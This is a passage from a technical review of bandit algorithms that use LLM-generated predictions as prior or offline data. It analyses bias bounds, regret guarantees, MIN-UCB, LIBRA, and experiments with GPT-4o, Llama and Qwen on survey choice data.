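The index is a true upper confidence bound only if α is at least β + B₀. In the hand-worked example, B₀ is √1,000 × 0.6, or about 19. Dividing by √1,000 gives a margin of 0.6, which raises A's index to at least 0.9, so the learner tries A in the first round. But a designer who knew B₀ would already know how wrong the advice was. Some algorithms instead require a bias bound, a limit on the error that the designer has to know in advance.

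A wider margin also leads to more exploration. The regret bound for the warm start is (β + B₀)√(Td), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. A cold start has a prior error too, because LinUCB begins with every weight at zero. Its B₀ is the length of θ*, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Bayley and colleagues conclude that a warm start helps if

B₀ of the warm start < length of θ*.

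The paper calls this a sufficient condition for the warm start to be provably better, but the condition shows only that the warm start has a smaller upper bound on regret, and only if the β terms are about equal.

The condition is also very strict when there are many pseudo-observations. For A and B, the length of θ* is √(0.9² + 0.5²), or 1.03. If the entry for B is exact and each arm has 1,000 pseudo-observations, the entry for A must be within 0.03 of the true value. An entry of 0.8 doesn't meet the condition, even though it ranks the arms correctly and would help the learner. With 10 pseudo-observations per arm, the entry for A can be off by up to 0.33.

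### Flipped labels and systematic mismatch

The analysis covers two ways simulated choices can be wrong. In one, a random share p of the labels is flipped, so an arm with true mean m appears to have mean (1 − 2p)m + p. For A this is 0.9 − 0.8p, while B stays at 0.5. A's apparent mean is 0.7 if a quarter of the labels are flipped and 0.5 if half are. At three quarters it is 0.3, as in the hand-worked example.

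B₀ grows roughly in proportion to p. With 1,000 pseudo-observations per arm, the sufficient condition fails when about 4% of the labels are flipped, although the ranking of A and B stays correct until 50% are flipped.

The other kind of error is a systematic mismatch, where simulated users want different things from real ones. More synthetic data then makes matters worse, because the fitted weights converge on the wrong values while their estimated uncertainty shrinks. If A's simulated reward is 0.3, B₀ is 6 with 100 pseudo-observations and 19 with 1,000. Random errors that favour neither option mostly average out, and their contribution to B₀ doesn't keep growing with N.

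A prior can also fit a population well and still be wrong for some of its members. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) gives the example of dosing the cancer drug 5-FU. Some patients lack DPD, an enzyme that breaks the drug down, and a model that omits this deficiency is badly wrong for them. The paper derives the minimum exploration a learner needs when its prior is confidently wrong. A designer can compute this minimum before treating the first patient, using the weight of the prior, the difference between doses and the confidence required.

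### The experiment with three surveys

Bayley and colleagues tested warm starts on the vaccine survey and two others. In one, 1,714 Americans chose which of two hypothetical immigrants to admit. In the other, about 2,100 people chose among holiday destinations in the United States, and the researchers reduced these to choices between two destinations. The simulated choices came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, and the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. The researchers accessed the two GPT models in September and October 2025, and none of the four models is current. Each result is an average over 10 runs.

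They then corrupted the simulated choices on purpose, by flipping a random share of them. With GPT-4o on vaccines, regret changed as follows relative to a cold start:

| Labels flipped | With 1,000 synthetic examples | With 10,000 synthetic examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −7.8% | −11.5% |
| 30% | −4.2% | −7.5% |
| 40% | −2.2% | −3.0% |
| 50% | +3.9% | +7.8% |
| 70% | +7.9% | +32.4% |

Increasing the synthetic dataset from 1,000 to 10,000 examples improved results by less than 4 percentage points when the labels were left unchanged, but worsened them by more than 24 points when 70% of the labels were flipped. A designer who doubts the LLM therefore has good reason to use the smaller set.

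The learner still benefits at 40%, even though other researchers have found that LLMs predict these same respondents poorly. *Large Language Models for Market Research* (2024) reports substantial differences between human answers and those of every model tested. In *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (2026), GPT-4o was barely better than random guessing, although it was given only the vaccines' attributes and nothing about the respondent. The learner probably benefits because training averages over thousands of choices, so simulated choices that are right only slightly more often than chance can still teach it that people prefer, say, a more effective vaccine.

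Bayley and colleagues also replaced some of the labels with random ones, which did much less harm than flipping them. In the vaccine experiment, the warm start never became clearly worse than a cold start, even with 70% of labels replaced. Much of this difference arises because, with two options, a random label matches the original half the time, so replacing 70% is equivalent to flipping 35%. The flipping results show that GPT-4o's warm start still helps at that level. Replacing every label would be equivalent to flipping 50%, which did harm. Bayley and colleagues present the difference as one between uninformative and biased errors.

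In the travel survey, Qwen 3 raised regret without any added noise, by 1.4% with 1,000 examples, 2.4% with 3,000 and 2.5% with 10,000. The 95% interval for the largest set just includes zero, while the other two exclude it. The prompt may be partly responsible. It included a statement that some states had recently weakened democratic principles, which could have led the simulated travellers to care more about politics than the real ones did. The researchers used one fixed prompt per survey, so they can't separate the prompt's effect from the model's.

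The results with 50% of labels flipped give a rough check on how reliable such small differences are. The labels are then random whichever LLM produced them, so all four models should do about equally well. With 10,000 examples, they nearly do on vaccines and immigration, but on travel the results range from a 1.1% cut with GPT-4o to a 7.2% rise with Llama 3.1. The reported intervals are only about 1 point either way, so they probably miss some of the variation between synthetic datasets, and differences of 2 or 3 points on travel may be due to chance.

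Regret in these surveys includes every real choice that the learner failed to match, even those that no model could have predicted. An 11.5% cut in total regret is therefore a larger percentage cut in the avoidable part, which affects how the percentages carry over to real bandits.

More importantly, these surveys leave out the worst danger of a warm start, which is that bad advice can cut off the evidence that would correct it. The surveys amount to full feedback, because when the learner's choice earns 0, the other option would have earned 1. LinUCB describes each pair by the difference between the options, and it learns about the same weights whichever it picks. In the encoding that Alamdari and colleagues used for vaccines, the two options also have equal margins, which cancel out, so exploration doesn't affect the choice. Bad advice only slows the learner in such a test. In a live system,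 where it can also block correction, the harm could be much greater than 32%.

### The same model, nine months apart

Bayley and colleagues had also collected simulated choices from GPT-3.5 Turbo in January and February 2025. They compared these with the ones from September and October, using the same settings. With 1,000 synthetic examples and no added noise, the cut in regret shrank

- from 17.6% to 7.2% on vaccines
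- from 13.0% to 0.9% on immigration
- from 4.5% to 2.5% on travel.

With 10,000 examples, it shrank from 4.0% to almost nothing on immigration and from 4.1% to 2.6% on travel. The vaccine results for 10,000 examples are identical in both periods, to the last digit, at every reported noise level. One set was probably copied from the other, so these results provide no evidence about drift.

The comparison covers only two dates, and some of the difference may come from chance variation between synthetic datasets. Still, a designer who tested a warm start in January could not have assumed that a model with the same name would work as well in September.

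### Does B₀ predict when a warm start helps?

To estimate B₀, Bayley and colleagues fitted one set of weights to the synthetic choices and another to the real ones. The table gives this estimate, followed by the change in regret with 10,000 examples and no added noise.

| Model | Vaccines | Immigration | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.4, −11.5% | 56.2, −0.5% | 26.9, −3.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.0, −9.5% | 57.1, 0.0% | 28.1, −2.6% |
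| Llama 3.1 | 46.2, −10.6% | 59.2, +1.4% | 28.2, −0.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 62.3, −7.1% | 56.9, −0.2% | 28.9, +2.5% |

Within each survey, a lower B₀ always goes with a better result. Three perfect rankings of four models would occur by chance about once in 14,000 tries. This is good evidence that the link between B₀ and the results is real, even though the differences on immigration are well within the margin of error.

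The relationship does not hold across surveys. B₀ is lowest on travel, where one model did harm, and much higher on vaccines, where all four helped, so no single cut-off on B₀ could separate good warm starts from bad ones.

The sufficient condition was supposed to supply the cut-off, but the researchers never estimated the other side of it, the length of θ*. They could easily have done so from the weights they had already fitted to the real choices. For the condition to hold for GPT-4o on vaccines, the length would have to exceed 44, which would take, for example, nearly 2,000 weights of size 1. The length could be that large if the features were scaled to be very small, but it seems more likely that the condition failed even here, where the warm start worked best. If so, the theory doesn't explain the success, though this wouldn't refute it, because a warm start can help even when a sufficient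 condition fails.

The regret bound doesn't apply to the experiments either, because it requires α to be at least β + B₀. Bayley and colleagues set α to 10 throughout, but their estimates of B₀ ranged from 27 to 62.

A designer also could not have used these estimates to decide whether to trust the LLM, because computing them required the real respondents' choices, which a cold-started learner lacks. Bayley and colleagues leave to future work a less demanding check that could flag a harmful prior before deployment.

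## Can a learner gain from good advice and lose nothing from bad advice?

A learner can, but only if it is given a limit in advance on how wrong the advice might be. With this limit, called the bias bound (V), it can benefit from good advice and still keep the baseline's rate of regret when the advice is bad. Otherwise, a learner that has much less regret than the baseline when the advice is good will do much worse than the baseline on some problem where the same advice is bad. The hard part is finding a V that holds for an LLM.

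### The price of favouring one arm

Once it has received advice, a learner is a bandit algorithm that favours some arms over others. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) shows how much favouring one arm must weaken the guarantees for others. Suppose a learner with K arms and T rounds guarantees regret of at most B on every problem where its favoured arm is best. Then there is another arm for which its worst-case regret, when that arm is best, is at least of order TK/B. The frontier in the title is the set of guarantees that can't be improved for one arm without being worsened for another.

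The proof compares problems that look alike until the learner tries the neglected arm. With two arms, 10,000 rounds and B = 20, the guarantee must hold even if the neglected arm is worse by only 0.05. Each pull of it then loses 0.05 of reward on average, so the guarantee allows about 20/0.05 = 400 pulls. If the neglected arm is instead better by 0.05, the learner needs about 1/0.05² = 400 pulls of it to notice, which is all the guarantee allows. There is a substantial chance that the learner doesn't notice and stays with the favoured arm for most of the run, losing up to 0.05 × 10,000 = 500.

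For two arms, this rough calculation gives a regret of T/B = 500 on the other arm, or √T = 100 on each arm if the regret is split evenly. The abstract's formula, TK/B, gives 1,000 on the other arm, or about 141 on each with an even split. Both leave out constants, and the constants in the proof are weak. For B = 20, the proof guarantees only that regret on the other arm is at least about 5 over 10,000 rounds and about 700 over a million. The formula is therefore a better guide to how this regret grows than to its exact size.

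Favouring one arm raises the regret for other arms more when there are more arms, because the learner has to explore each neglected arm separately. With ten arms, an even split gives a regret of about 300 for each. Limiting the regret for one arm to 20 raises the regret for some other arm to about 4,500, nearly half the maximum possible.

Lattimore also gives algorithms that come close to the frontier. One is essentially UCB1 with a penalty of (Bᵢ/T)√(ln T) subtracted from the index of arm i, where Bᵢ is the regret the designer allows when that arm is best. Allowances of 20 and 500 give penalties of 0.006 and 0.15. In the example of A and B, the regret over 10,000 rounds would then be roughly 25 if the learner favoured A and 114 if it favoured B, compared with 46 for UCB1. Favouring B does limited harm because the arms differ by 0.4, much more than the penalty. When the arms are closer, the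 penalty can keep the learner from finding the better one for the whole run.

The learner can still gain on average. If the advisor names the better of two arms with a known probability p, the designer can choose B to minimise pB + (1 − p)T/B. The minimum is 2√(p(1 − p)) × √T, which for p = 0.9 is 60 instead of 100. The learner then loses about 33 when the advisor is right and 300 when it is wrong. A designer who runs thousands of bandits might accept that, even though bad advice raises the loss from 100 to 300.

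### Why full feedback is different

If the learner sees every arm's reward in every round, it can favour one arm with little increase in its regret against the others. Lattimore cites a 2005 result of Hutter and Poland, in which the learner gives each arm a starting weight ρ, with the weights adding up to 1. Its regret against an arm is then of order √(T ln(1/ρ)). The table compares this with the bandit frontier for two arms and 10,000 rounds, again without constants.

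| Regret if the favoured arm is best | Regret if the other arm is best, bandit feedback | Regret if the other arm is best, full feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 68 |
| 50 | 200 | 123 |
| 20 | 500 | 180 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 303 |

Under full feedback, a learner can keep its regret to about 1 against the favoured option and about 300 against the other, which is only a few times the regret with equal weights. Under bandit feedback, the same guarantee for the favoured arm gives the learner no protection if the other arm is best. Lattimore also cites Even-Dar and colleagues (2008), who studied improved regret against a mixture of options, and Sani, Neu and Lazaric (2014), who showed how to combine full-feedback algorithms with little added regret.

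The proof's limit on evidence does not hold under full feedback. A bandit learner with B = 20 can pull the neglected arm only about 400 times, and it sees that arm's reward only when it pulls it. With full feedback, it can stay with the favoured arm and still see 10,000 rewards from the other one. If the other arm is better by 0.05, the learner will detect this early and switch.

### Why unlimited doubt leaves nothing to gain

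A worst-case bound can hide a lot, so it is worth asking whether advice could at least improve regret on particular problems. Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, study a learner that starts with a set of offline rewards for each arm, whose means may differ from the real ones. An LLM's simulated rewards fit this description. On a problem where arm a falls short of the best arm by Δ(a), the regret bound of UCB is of order ln T/Δ(a), summed over the inferior arms. Cheung and Lyu say that an algorithm outperforms UCB if

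- its regret bound is of smaller order than this when the offline and real means agree, and
- its regret bound is still of this order when they don't, however large the difference.

They prove that no algorithm meets both conditions if it knows nothing about the difference beyond what the data show.

The example of A and B shows how the proof works. Suppose an LLM predicts a reward of 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, and generates unlimited simulated rewards. Its predictions could be right, or A's true reward could be 0.9. The simulated data are identical in both cases, so the learner can distinguish them only by actually pulling A.

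In the first world, UCB1 pulls A about 690 times over a million rounds, for a regret of about 140. Suppose an advised learner avoids nearly all of this regret by pulling A only twice on average. Two pulls provide only weak evidence about A, so by the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which Cheung and Lyu also use, this learner has at least a 6% chance in the second world of not pulling A in at least half the rounds. Its regret there is at least 12,000, compared with 69 for UCB1.

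Ten pulls of A would nearly remove this particular danger, since the same inequality then guarantees a loss of only about 3. But A's mean reward might also be 0.55, and evidence against that value takes about eight times as many pulls. To protect against every value above 0.5, a learner has to keep exploring at a rate that grows with ln T, as UCB does without advice.

In the formal version, rewards are normally distributed and the second arm's mean reward is lower by T^(−β), with β below 1/2. If an algorithm's regret on that problem is smaller than UCB's by a factor of T^ε, its regret on a matching problem with the same offline data is at least of order T^(1−β), which exceeds √T.

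This rules out savings by a factor that grows with the horizon. Another lower bound in the paper covers savings by smaller factors. If a learner's regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem, and the advice can be wrong by any amount, then the leading term of its regret is at least 2 ln T/Δ(a) for each inferior arm, even when the advice is perfect. A saving that stops growing as T increases is still possible, so the theorem is consistent with the gains that Alamdari, Bayley and their colleagues found in the early rounds of a warm start.

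Some earlier algorithms don't need a bias bound, but Cheung and Lyu show that they gain nothing here. ARROW-CB, from 2019, sets the weight on offline data automatically, but for ordinary separate arms its regret bound is at least of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3), or about 585 for two arms and 10,000 rounds. That is worse than the bound of order √(KT) without advice, which is about 141.

Another family of guarantees depends on the total squared error of the predictions, measured against individual rewards, which vary even when the predicted averages are perfect. An advisor that correctly predicts an average of 0.5 for B is still off by 0.5 every time, because each customer is either satisfied (1) or not (0). With perfect averages for both A and B, the bound over 10,000 rounds is still about 240. The theorem itself covers advice that arrives before the run, so it does not rule out designs that pair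 predictions with real rewards from the same rounds.

### MIN-UCB: two upper bounds, and the smaller one counts

Cheung and Lyu then assume that the designer knows a bias bound for each arm, a number V(a) at least as large as the distance between the arm's offline mean and its real mean. Their algorithm, MIN-UCB, computes two upper confidence bounds for each arm. If the learner has n real observations and s offline ones, and L is a logarithmic term that grows slowly with the number of rounds, these are

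- the average of the real rewards + √(2L/n)
- the average of all n + s rewards + √(2L/(n + s)) + V × s/(n + s).

The last term allows for the most that the advisor's error could shift the pooled average. If V is valid, the true mean is very likely below both bounds, so the learner can safely use the smaller one. It then pulls the arm whose smaller bound is highest.

Suppose an arm has 20 real and 180 offline observations, both sets have the same average, and L is ln 1,000. The margin is 0.83 for the real data and 0.26 + 0.9V for the pooled data. The pooled bound is smaller as long as V is below about 0.63. Above that, the learner ignores the offline data for this arm. The cut-off falls as real data accumulate, here with L held fixed:

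| Real observations | Margin from real data | Pooled margin before the bias term | Offline data count if V is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 2,000 | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.04 |

An LLM can generate as many simulated rewards as the designer likes. As s grows, the pooled bound approaches the LLM's average prediction plus V. MIN-UCB then amounts to running UCB with each arm's index capped at that value.

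If the LLM correctly predicts 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, and V is 0.1, B's index can't exceed 0.6. A's index is very likely to stay above 0.9, so the learner almost never returns to B. If V is 0.5, B's limit is 1.0 and the advice has no useful effect.

### How much a valid bound saves

The regret bound of MIN-UCB makes this precise. It is UCB's bound minus a saving for each inferior arm, which can reduce that arm's share to almost nothing. The saving is

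s × Δ × (1 − ω/Δ)², where ω = V + (offline mean − real mean),

as long as ω is smaller than Δ. Otherwise it is zero. In effect, one offline observation is worth (1 − ω/Δ)² real ones. If the LLM is exactly right about B, where Δ is 0.4, a simulated reward counts for 0.56 of a real one when V is 0.1, 0.25 when V is 0.2 and 0.06 when V is 0.3. From 0.4 upwards it counts for nothing.

The direction of the error also matters. If V is 0.1 and the LLM underestimates B by 0.1, ω is zero and each simulated reward has full value, because a low estimate of a bad arm makes the learner less likely to try it. If the LLM overestimates B by 0.1, the value falls to 0.25. Cheung and Lyu prove a nearly matching lower bound, so no algorithm with the same information can save much more in the long run.

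With the constants from the proof, MIN-UCB guarantees a regret of at most about 3,100 on A and B over 10,000 rounds when it ignores the advice. If the LLM is exact and V = 0.1, about 14,000 simulated rewards for B lower that guarantee to about 1. The first figure is very loose, but the second shows how much a valid bound can help.

A guarantee that covers all problems at once needs a much more accurate LLM. Apart from constants and logarithms, it is the smaller of √(KT) and

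(1/√τ + V) × T,

where V is now the largest bias bound of any arm. τ measures how evenly the data cover the arms. It is the number of observations that the least-observed arm would have if the learner spent all T pulls on levelling up the arms with the fewest. With unlimited simulated data, 1/√τ vanishes and the bound becomes VT. To improve on √(KT), V then has to be below √(K/T), which is 0.014 for two arms and 10,000 rounds. Over 100 rounds it only has to be below 0.14. Cheung and Lyu show that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor.

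Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2025) found in *Contextual Online Pricing with (Biased) Offline Data* that the requirement is less strict for pricing. They assume that demand depends linearly on price and on features of the product. Revenue is then almost flat near the best price, so a small pricing error reduces revenue in proportion to the square of the error. The bias therefore adds V²T to the regret instead of VT. With V = 0.05 and T = 10,000 rounds, that is 25 instead of 500, ignoring constant factors.

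### What "never worse" means for MIN-UCB

Both papers describe their algorithms as at least as good as learning without offline data, but this is a guarantee about rates. Cheung and Lyu's version is better than most because it refers to UCB's rate on each problem, not just to the worst case over all problems. It still allows more regret than the baseline.

One reason is that the theorem uses wider margins than UCB1. If MIN-UCB ignored the advice and used those margins, it would pull B about 370 times in 10,000 rounds and lose about 150, compared with 46 for UCB1. It would match a UCB algorithm with equally wide margins, but a designer who switched to it from UCB1 would lose more.

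Even with UCB1's own margins, correct advice can do slight harm. Suppose the designer knows that A pays exactly 0.9 and knows nothing about B. A's index is then fixed at 0.9, without the margin that would normally raise it, so B's index exceeds A's more often and the learner tries B more. By Han and colleagues' equation, regret over 10,000 rounds is about 38 with ordinary UCB and about 46 with the exact value for A. Regret rises by about a fifth even though the advice is perfect and V is valid, so MIN-UCB doesn't satisfy the every-problem reading.

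Cheung and Lyu tested MIN-UCB on four arms with real means of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The offline means were 0.4 for the best arm and 0.6 for the others, so the offline data ranked the best arm last. They gave the learner 10,000 offline rewards per arm and averaged the results over 100 runs of 10,000 rounds each. When V was small for the inferior arms, MIN-UCB and a version that always used the pooled bound both did well. When V was large, MIN-UCB matched UCB, while the alternatives that always used the offline data did not. In a second set of runs with 1,000 to 3,000 offline rewards per arm, more offline data helped when V was small and made little difference when V was large.

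These experiments depend heavily on what the designer knew. The bias bound V was 0.4 for the best arm and, at the smallest setting, 0.1 for the others, and both values exactly matched the true errors. The offline mean was lower for the best arm than for the others, but adding V reversed the ranking, giving upper limits of 0.8 for the best arm and 0.7 for the rest. Someone who can set such bounds already knows a good deal about which arm is best. A designer with an LLM is more likely to have one rough V for all arms. With a common V of 0.4, the inferior arms would have had a limit of 1.0, far too high to exclude them.

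### When V is too low

If V is too high, the learner loses only the benefit of the advice. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, their algorithm did no worse than ordinary UCB when V was ten times the true bias, and did better than all the alternatives when V was 1.1 times the true bias. Learners that simply trusted the biased data did worse than learners that ignored it.

Setting V too low can do serious harm. Suppose the LLM predicts a mean reward of 0.3 for A, whose true mean is 0.9, and the designer sets V to 0.1 when a valid bound must be at least 0.6. With unlimited simulated data, A's index can never exceed 0.4. Once the learner's estimate for B settles near B's true mean of about 0.5, it never pulls A again and loses 0.4 per round, or about 4,000 over 10,000 rounds. With 10,000 simulated rewards, the pooled margin keeps growing, but so slowly that the learner needs more than 8 million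 rounds to return to A.

As in the warm start with pseudo-observations, the learner stops collecting the evidence that would correct its error. Even a real reward from A that contradicts the LLM doesn't help much, because MIN-UCB keeps using the smaller of the two bounds.

Here too, the serious harm comes from underestimating the best arm, in this case by more than V. A designer who suspects that an arm could be excellent should therefore give it a large V, but the designer does not know in advance which arm is best.

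Cheung and Lyu's theorem implies that the learner cannot estimate V from its own rewards without some loss. Zhang and colleagues built a pricing algorithm that tests prices for T^α rounds, then either relies on the offline data or discards them. With α = 1/4 and T = 10,000, its regret is of order 10 if the data are nearly unbiased and 1,000 at worst, compared with 100 for a learner without offline data. The worst case occurs when the bias is just too small for the test to detect. The product of the first two figures is T, as it is on Lattimore's frontier for two arms.

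### Finding the best arm instead of earning reward

Sometimes the designer wants to make a single decision, such as which treatment to adopt after a trial, with as few patients as possible. This problem is called best-arm identification. The learner must identify the best arm with error probability at most δ, using as few real pulls as possible.

Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025), in *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*, show that here too a learner can't benefit from offline data of unknown quality without risk. One step in their proof appears to fail when δ is small, but a lemma in the same paper supports a simpler argument. Under this lemma, the offline data and the real pulls together must supply the evidence needed to distinguish two problems. If the offline data are the same in both problems, the real pulls must supply all of it.

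Suppose an LLM correctly predicts that A has a mean reward of 0.3 and B has a mean reward of 0.5, and the learner wants 99% confidence that B is better. If the LLM could have been wrong by any amount, A's mean might be slightly above 0.5. By the lemma, the learner needs at least 45 real pulls of A on average to rule this out, however many simulated rewards it has. This requirement is stricter than the result on regret, which allows a saving that doesn't grow with the horizon. Every lower bound derived in this way for a learner without advice also holds for a learner with advice.

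LUCB-H, the algorithm of Yang and colleagues, extends MIN-UCB to both ends of the confidence interval. For each arm, it computes one interval from the real data and another from the pooled data with an allowance for V, then keeps the smaller upper bound and the larger lower bound. In each round it pulls the two arms with the highest upper bounds, and stops when the lower bound of the first is at least as high as the upper bound of the second.

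According to the theorem, the number of pulls is of the same order as without offline data, minus a saving for each inferior arm that the offline data describe well enough. The saving requires ω to be below Δ/4, whereas MIN-UCB only requires it to be below Δ. For B, with an exact LLM, V would have to be below 0.1 instead of 0.4. The stricter condition may come partly from the method of proof.

Yang and colleagues ran simulations with five arms, averaged over 1,000 trials. In one group, the best arm had a mean of 0.8 and the others 0.4. LUCB-H needed about as many pulls as the same algorithm without offline data when the offline means were misleading (0.4 for the best arm and 0.6 for the others), and far fewer when the offline means exaggerated the true differences (0.9 and 0.2). When the offline means were misleading about some inferior arms and helpful about others, LUCB-H saved pulls only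 on the arms where the data helped. The savings shrank as V increased.

They also tried bounds that were too low. Setting V to 0.1 or 0.15 for inferior arms whose true bias was 0.2 did little harm. When all arms shared a V that was too low, especially for the best arm, LUCB-H could do worse than the algorithm without offline data. This agrees with the analysis of A and B. The appendix reports how long the learner took to stop but not how often it named the wrong arm, which matters more in a medical trial. With V = 0.1 and an LLM that predicts 0.3 for A, the learner could quickly become certain that B is better and stop, leaving no later rewards to correct the mistake.

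### Where V could come from for an LLM

Cheung and Lyu suggest three sources for V: statistical methods based on several estimators, cross-validation, and expert judgement. The statistical methods need real data that resemble the new problem, but an LLM is attractive mainly when such data are scarce.

The LLM itself would be the easiest source, but there is little reason to trust it. The ranges that Qwen3-32B gave Arcanjo and colleagues were far too narrow. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* describes LLM reward predictions as poorly calibrated and inconsistent from round to round. The wording of the prompt also affects the error, so a V measured for one prompt may not hold for another. It also may not hold for a later version of the same model, as the drift in GPT-3.5 Turbo's results suggests.

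A better source for V is a record of the LLM's past errors. A company that tests headlines every day can compare the LLM's old predictions with the click rates that followed. If it has measured the error on 99 earlier headlines, it can use the largest as V. When a new headline comes from the same process, the chance that its error exceeds V is at most 1%.

In the example of A and B, a V that wrongly excludes A adds about 4,000 to the regret over 10,000 rounds. A 1% failure rate therefore adds about 40 on average, nearly as much as UCB1's entire regret of 46. Above about 1.2%, the average loss from these failures alone exceeds UCB1's regret. The tolerable failure rate falls as the number of rounds grows.

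V is more likely to fail for the best arm when there are many arms. Suppose the LLM makes the same prediction for 20 headlines. The best headline is then the one it underestimated most. If V fails for 1% of headlines, and these failures are independent underestimates, it fails for the best of 20 about 18% of the time. The company should therefore base V on the largest underestimate in each past experiment. That takes 99 earlier experiments instead of 99 headlines, and the resulting V may be too large to save anything.

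A designer can sometimes derive limits on an arm's mean reward from knowledge of how logged data arose. Huang and Wu (2024), in *Robustly Improving Bandit Algorithms with Confounded and Selection Biased Offline Data*, start from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others. The log may be misleading because a hidden factor influences both the choice and the reward, or because some cases are missing. The graph and the log may limit an arm's mean reward even when they don't determine it. For example, if the mean is an average over the values of some intermediate variable, it can't exceed the highest reward for any of those values.

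Their algorithm caps LinUCB's index at the upper limit, as MIN-UCB does with unlimited offline data. In a simulation with about 15,000 logged cases, the limits contained the true mean reward in all 16 reported contexts. The algorithm had less regret than LinUCB, while two learners that started from biased estimates had more. But the researchers generated the data from a known graph. Nobody has a comparable graph of how an LLM's training data led to its prediction for a particular headline, so the method doesn't carry over directly to LLM advice.

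In practice, designers may leave V out. *LOLA* (2024), a method for testing online content, also combines an ordinary UCB with a second bound that includes an LLM's predicted click rates. It counts each prediction as a number of imaginary impressions that the designer chooses. Unless the designer adds a term for the LLM's bias, this is MIN-UCB with V set to zero, and the designer can limit the harm from a wrong prediction only by keeping the number of imaginary impressions small.

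## Is it safe to consult the AI only when the learner is unsure?

Designers usually don't know enough about the LLM to set a valid bias bound. An alternative is to base the use of advice on the learner's own uncertainty. The learner follows the LLM while it has little data and relies on its own estimates once it has enough. LIBRA, the treatment-planning system from Cao and colleagues, works this way.

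The claim that LIBRA never does worse than a pure bandit algorithm doesn't hold for the rule as written. When the learner plays the LLM's choice instead of its own, it collects no data on its own choice, so it can stay unsure about the same arm forever. In the example of A and B, LIBRA can lose 400,000 over a million rounds, while the same bandit algorithm without an LLM loses about 35. Small changes to the rule restore a guarantee, but they also remove most of the benefit that good advice could provide over a long run.

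### A treatment and a change of habits

In each round, a patient arrives with d features. The patient can change some of them, such as diet, but not others, such as age. The learner picks one of K treatments and recommends a change of habits, which Cao and colleagues call a recourse. The change must be feasible, meaning that its total size is at most a given limit γ. As in LinUCB, the expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, with separate weights for each treatment, though the theory also allows an increasing function of such a sum.

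If the learner knew the weights, it could easily calculate the best change. When the limit is on ordinary (Euclidean) distance, the best change moves each changeable feature in proportion to its weight until it reaches the limit. In one of the paper's simulations, raising the diet score by one standard deviation lowers blood pressure by 2.12 mmHg, and raising physical activity by the same amount lowers it by 0.48 mmHg. With a limit of 3 standard deviations, the best change raises diet by about 2.9 standard deviations and activity by about 0.7.

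The learner has to estimate the weights, so it uses the same optimism as other UCB algorithms. For each treatment, it searches for the feasible change and plausible weights that together give the highest reward, then proposes the best pair of treatment and change. This algorithm, GLRB, is the baseline for LIBRA. Its regret is at most of order d√(KT), up to logarithmic factors. This bound assumes that the search finds the true optimum, but the paper's fast search method can stop at a local one.

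LIBRA adds one rule to GLRB. The learner computes the confidence width of the pair that GLRB proposes and compares it with a threshold w (Cao and colleagues write Δ). If the width is at most w, the learner plays the proposed pair; otherwise, it asks the LLM for a pair and plays that. In both cases it updates its estimates with the observed reward.

The rule never uses the rewards from the LLM's choices to judge the LLM, but other designs do. For example, *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) treats consulting an expert as an extra arm of a contextual bandit, so the learner learns the reward from consulting that expert.

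### What the four theorems state

The warm-start theorem covers a single round. If the LLM's pair is within η of the best pair, and the true weights lie within their confidence ranges, the loss in that round is at most

max{1, η/w} × min{w, width of GLRB's proposal}.

The proof is correct. If the width exceeds w, the learner plays the LLM's pair and loses at most η. Otherwise it plays its own proposal, whose loss can't exceed its width.

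Cao and colleagues conclude that LIBRA is guaranteed to improve on the bandit if the advice is accurate enough and w is set cautiously. But their theorem compares upper bounds on the losses, and LIBRA's actual loss can be higher than the bandit's even when its bound is lower. A bandit often proposes the best arm while it is still unsure. Its loss is then zero, however wide the confidence range, so the LLM's choice cannot be better and may be worse.

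The LLM-effort theorem bounds how many of the T rounds the learner spends following the LLM. The bound grows like (ln T)²/w², so a learner with a higher threshold w stops following the LLM sooner.

The improvement theorem assumes that the LLM is within η of the best pair in every round. Summing the one-round limits then gives the bound quoted earlier, max{1, η/w} × min{wT, F}, where F is the regret bound of GLRB alone.

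The fourth theorem is a lower bound. Suppose an algorithm has an advisor whose choices never lose more than η. On some problem, its regret is still at least of order

min{ηT, max(γm√(KT), √(dKT))},

where m is the number of changeable features. This nearly matches the improvement theorem when γ is fixed and most features are changeable. The construction behind the term with γ also requires K to be at most e^(m/8), so even for two treatments it needs at least six changeable features. The paper's blood-pressure study has two.

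### A promise that depends on η

The improvement theorem's full guarantee holds only if w is at least the advisor gap η. Cao and colleagues suggest setting w from clinicians' assessments of the LLM or adjusting the threshold during the run, but their theorems cover only a fixed w.

The advisor gap is also pessimistic, because it is the largest loss in any round. Suppose an LLM gives the best advice to 99 patients out of 100, and its advice to the other one loses 0.4. Its η is 0.4, even though a learner that always followed it would lose only 0.004 per round on average.

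A designer who does know η can get the improvement theorem's guarantee for w = η with a much simpler rule. Always following the LLM loses at most ηT, and never following it loses at most F. Before the first round, the designer picks the option with the smaller limit, which guarantees a loss of at most min{ηT, F}. For A and B over a million rounds, F is about 77,000 with the settings described below, so the designer would always follow the LLM if η is below 0.077 and otherwise ignore it.

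Where the lower bound matches, no algorithm that knows only η can guarantee a much better rate than this one-off choice. On a particular problem, a learner could still beat both options by using the LLM early and its own estimates later. LIBRA is attractive because it might do this, but the improvement theorem would not show that it does, even if the proof were sound.

### Why the learner can stay unsure

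GLRB's guarantee holds because an arm's width shrinks when the learner plays it. If the only feature is a constant, the width after n plays is roughly proportional to 1/√n. The widths of the arms played, summed over T rounds, therefore grow only about as fast as √T. The loss in each round is at most the width of the arm that GLRB plays, so total regret can't grow faster than this sum.

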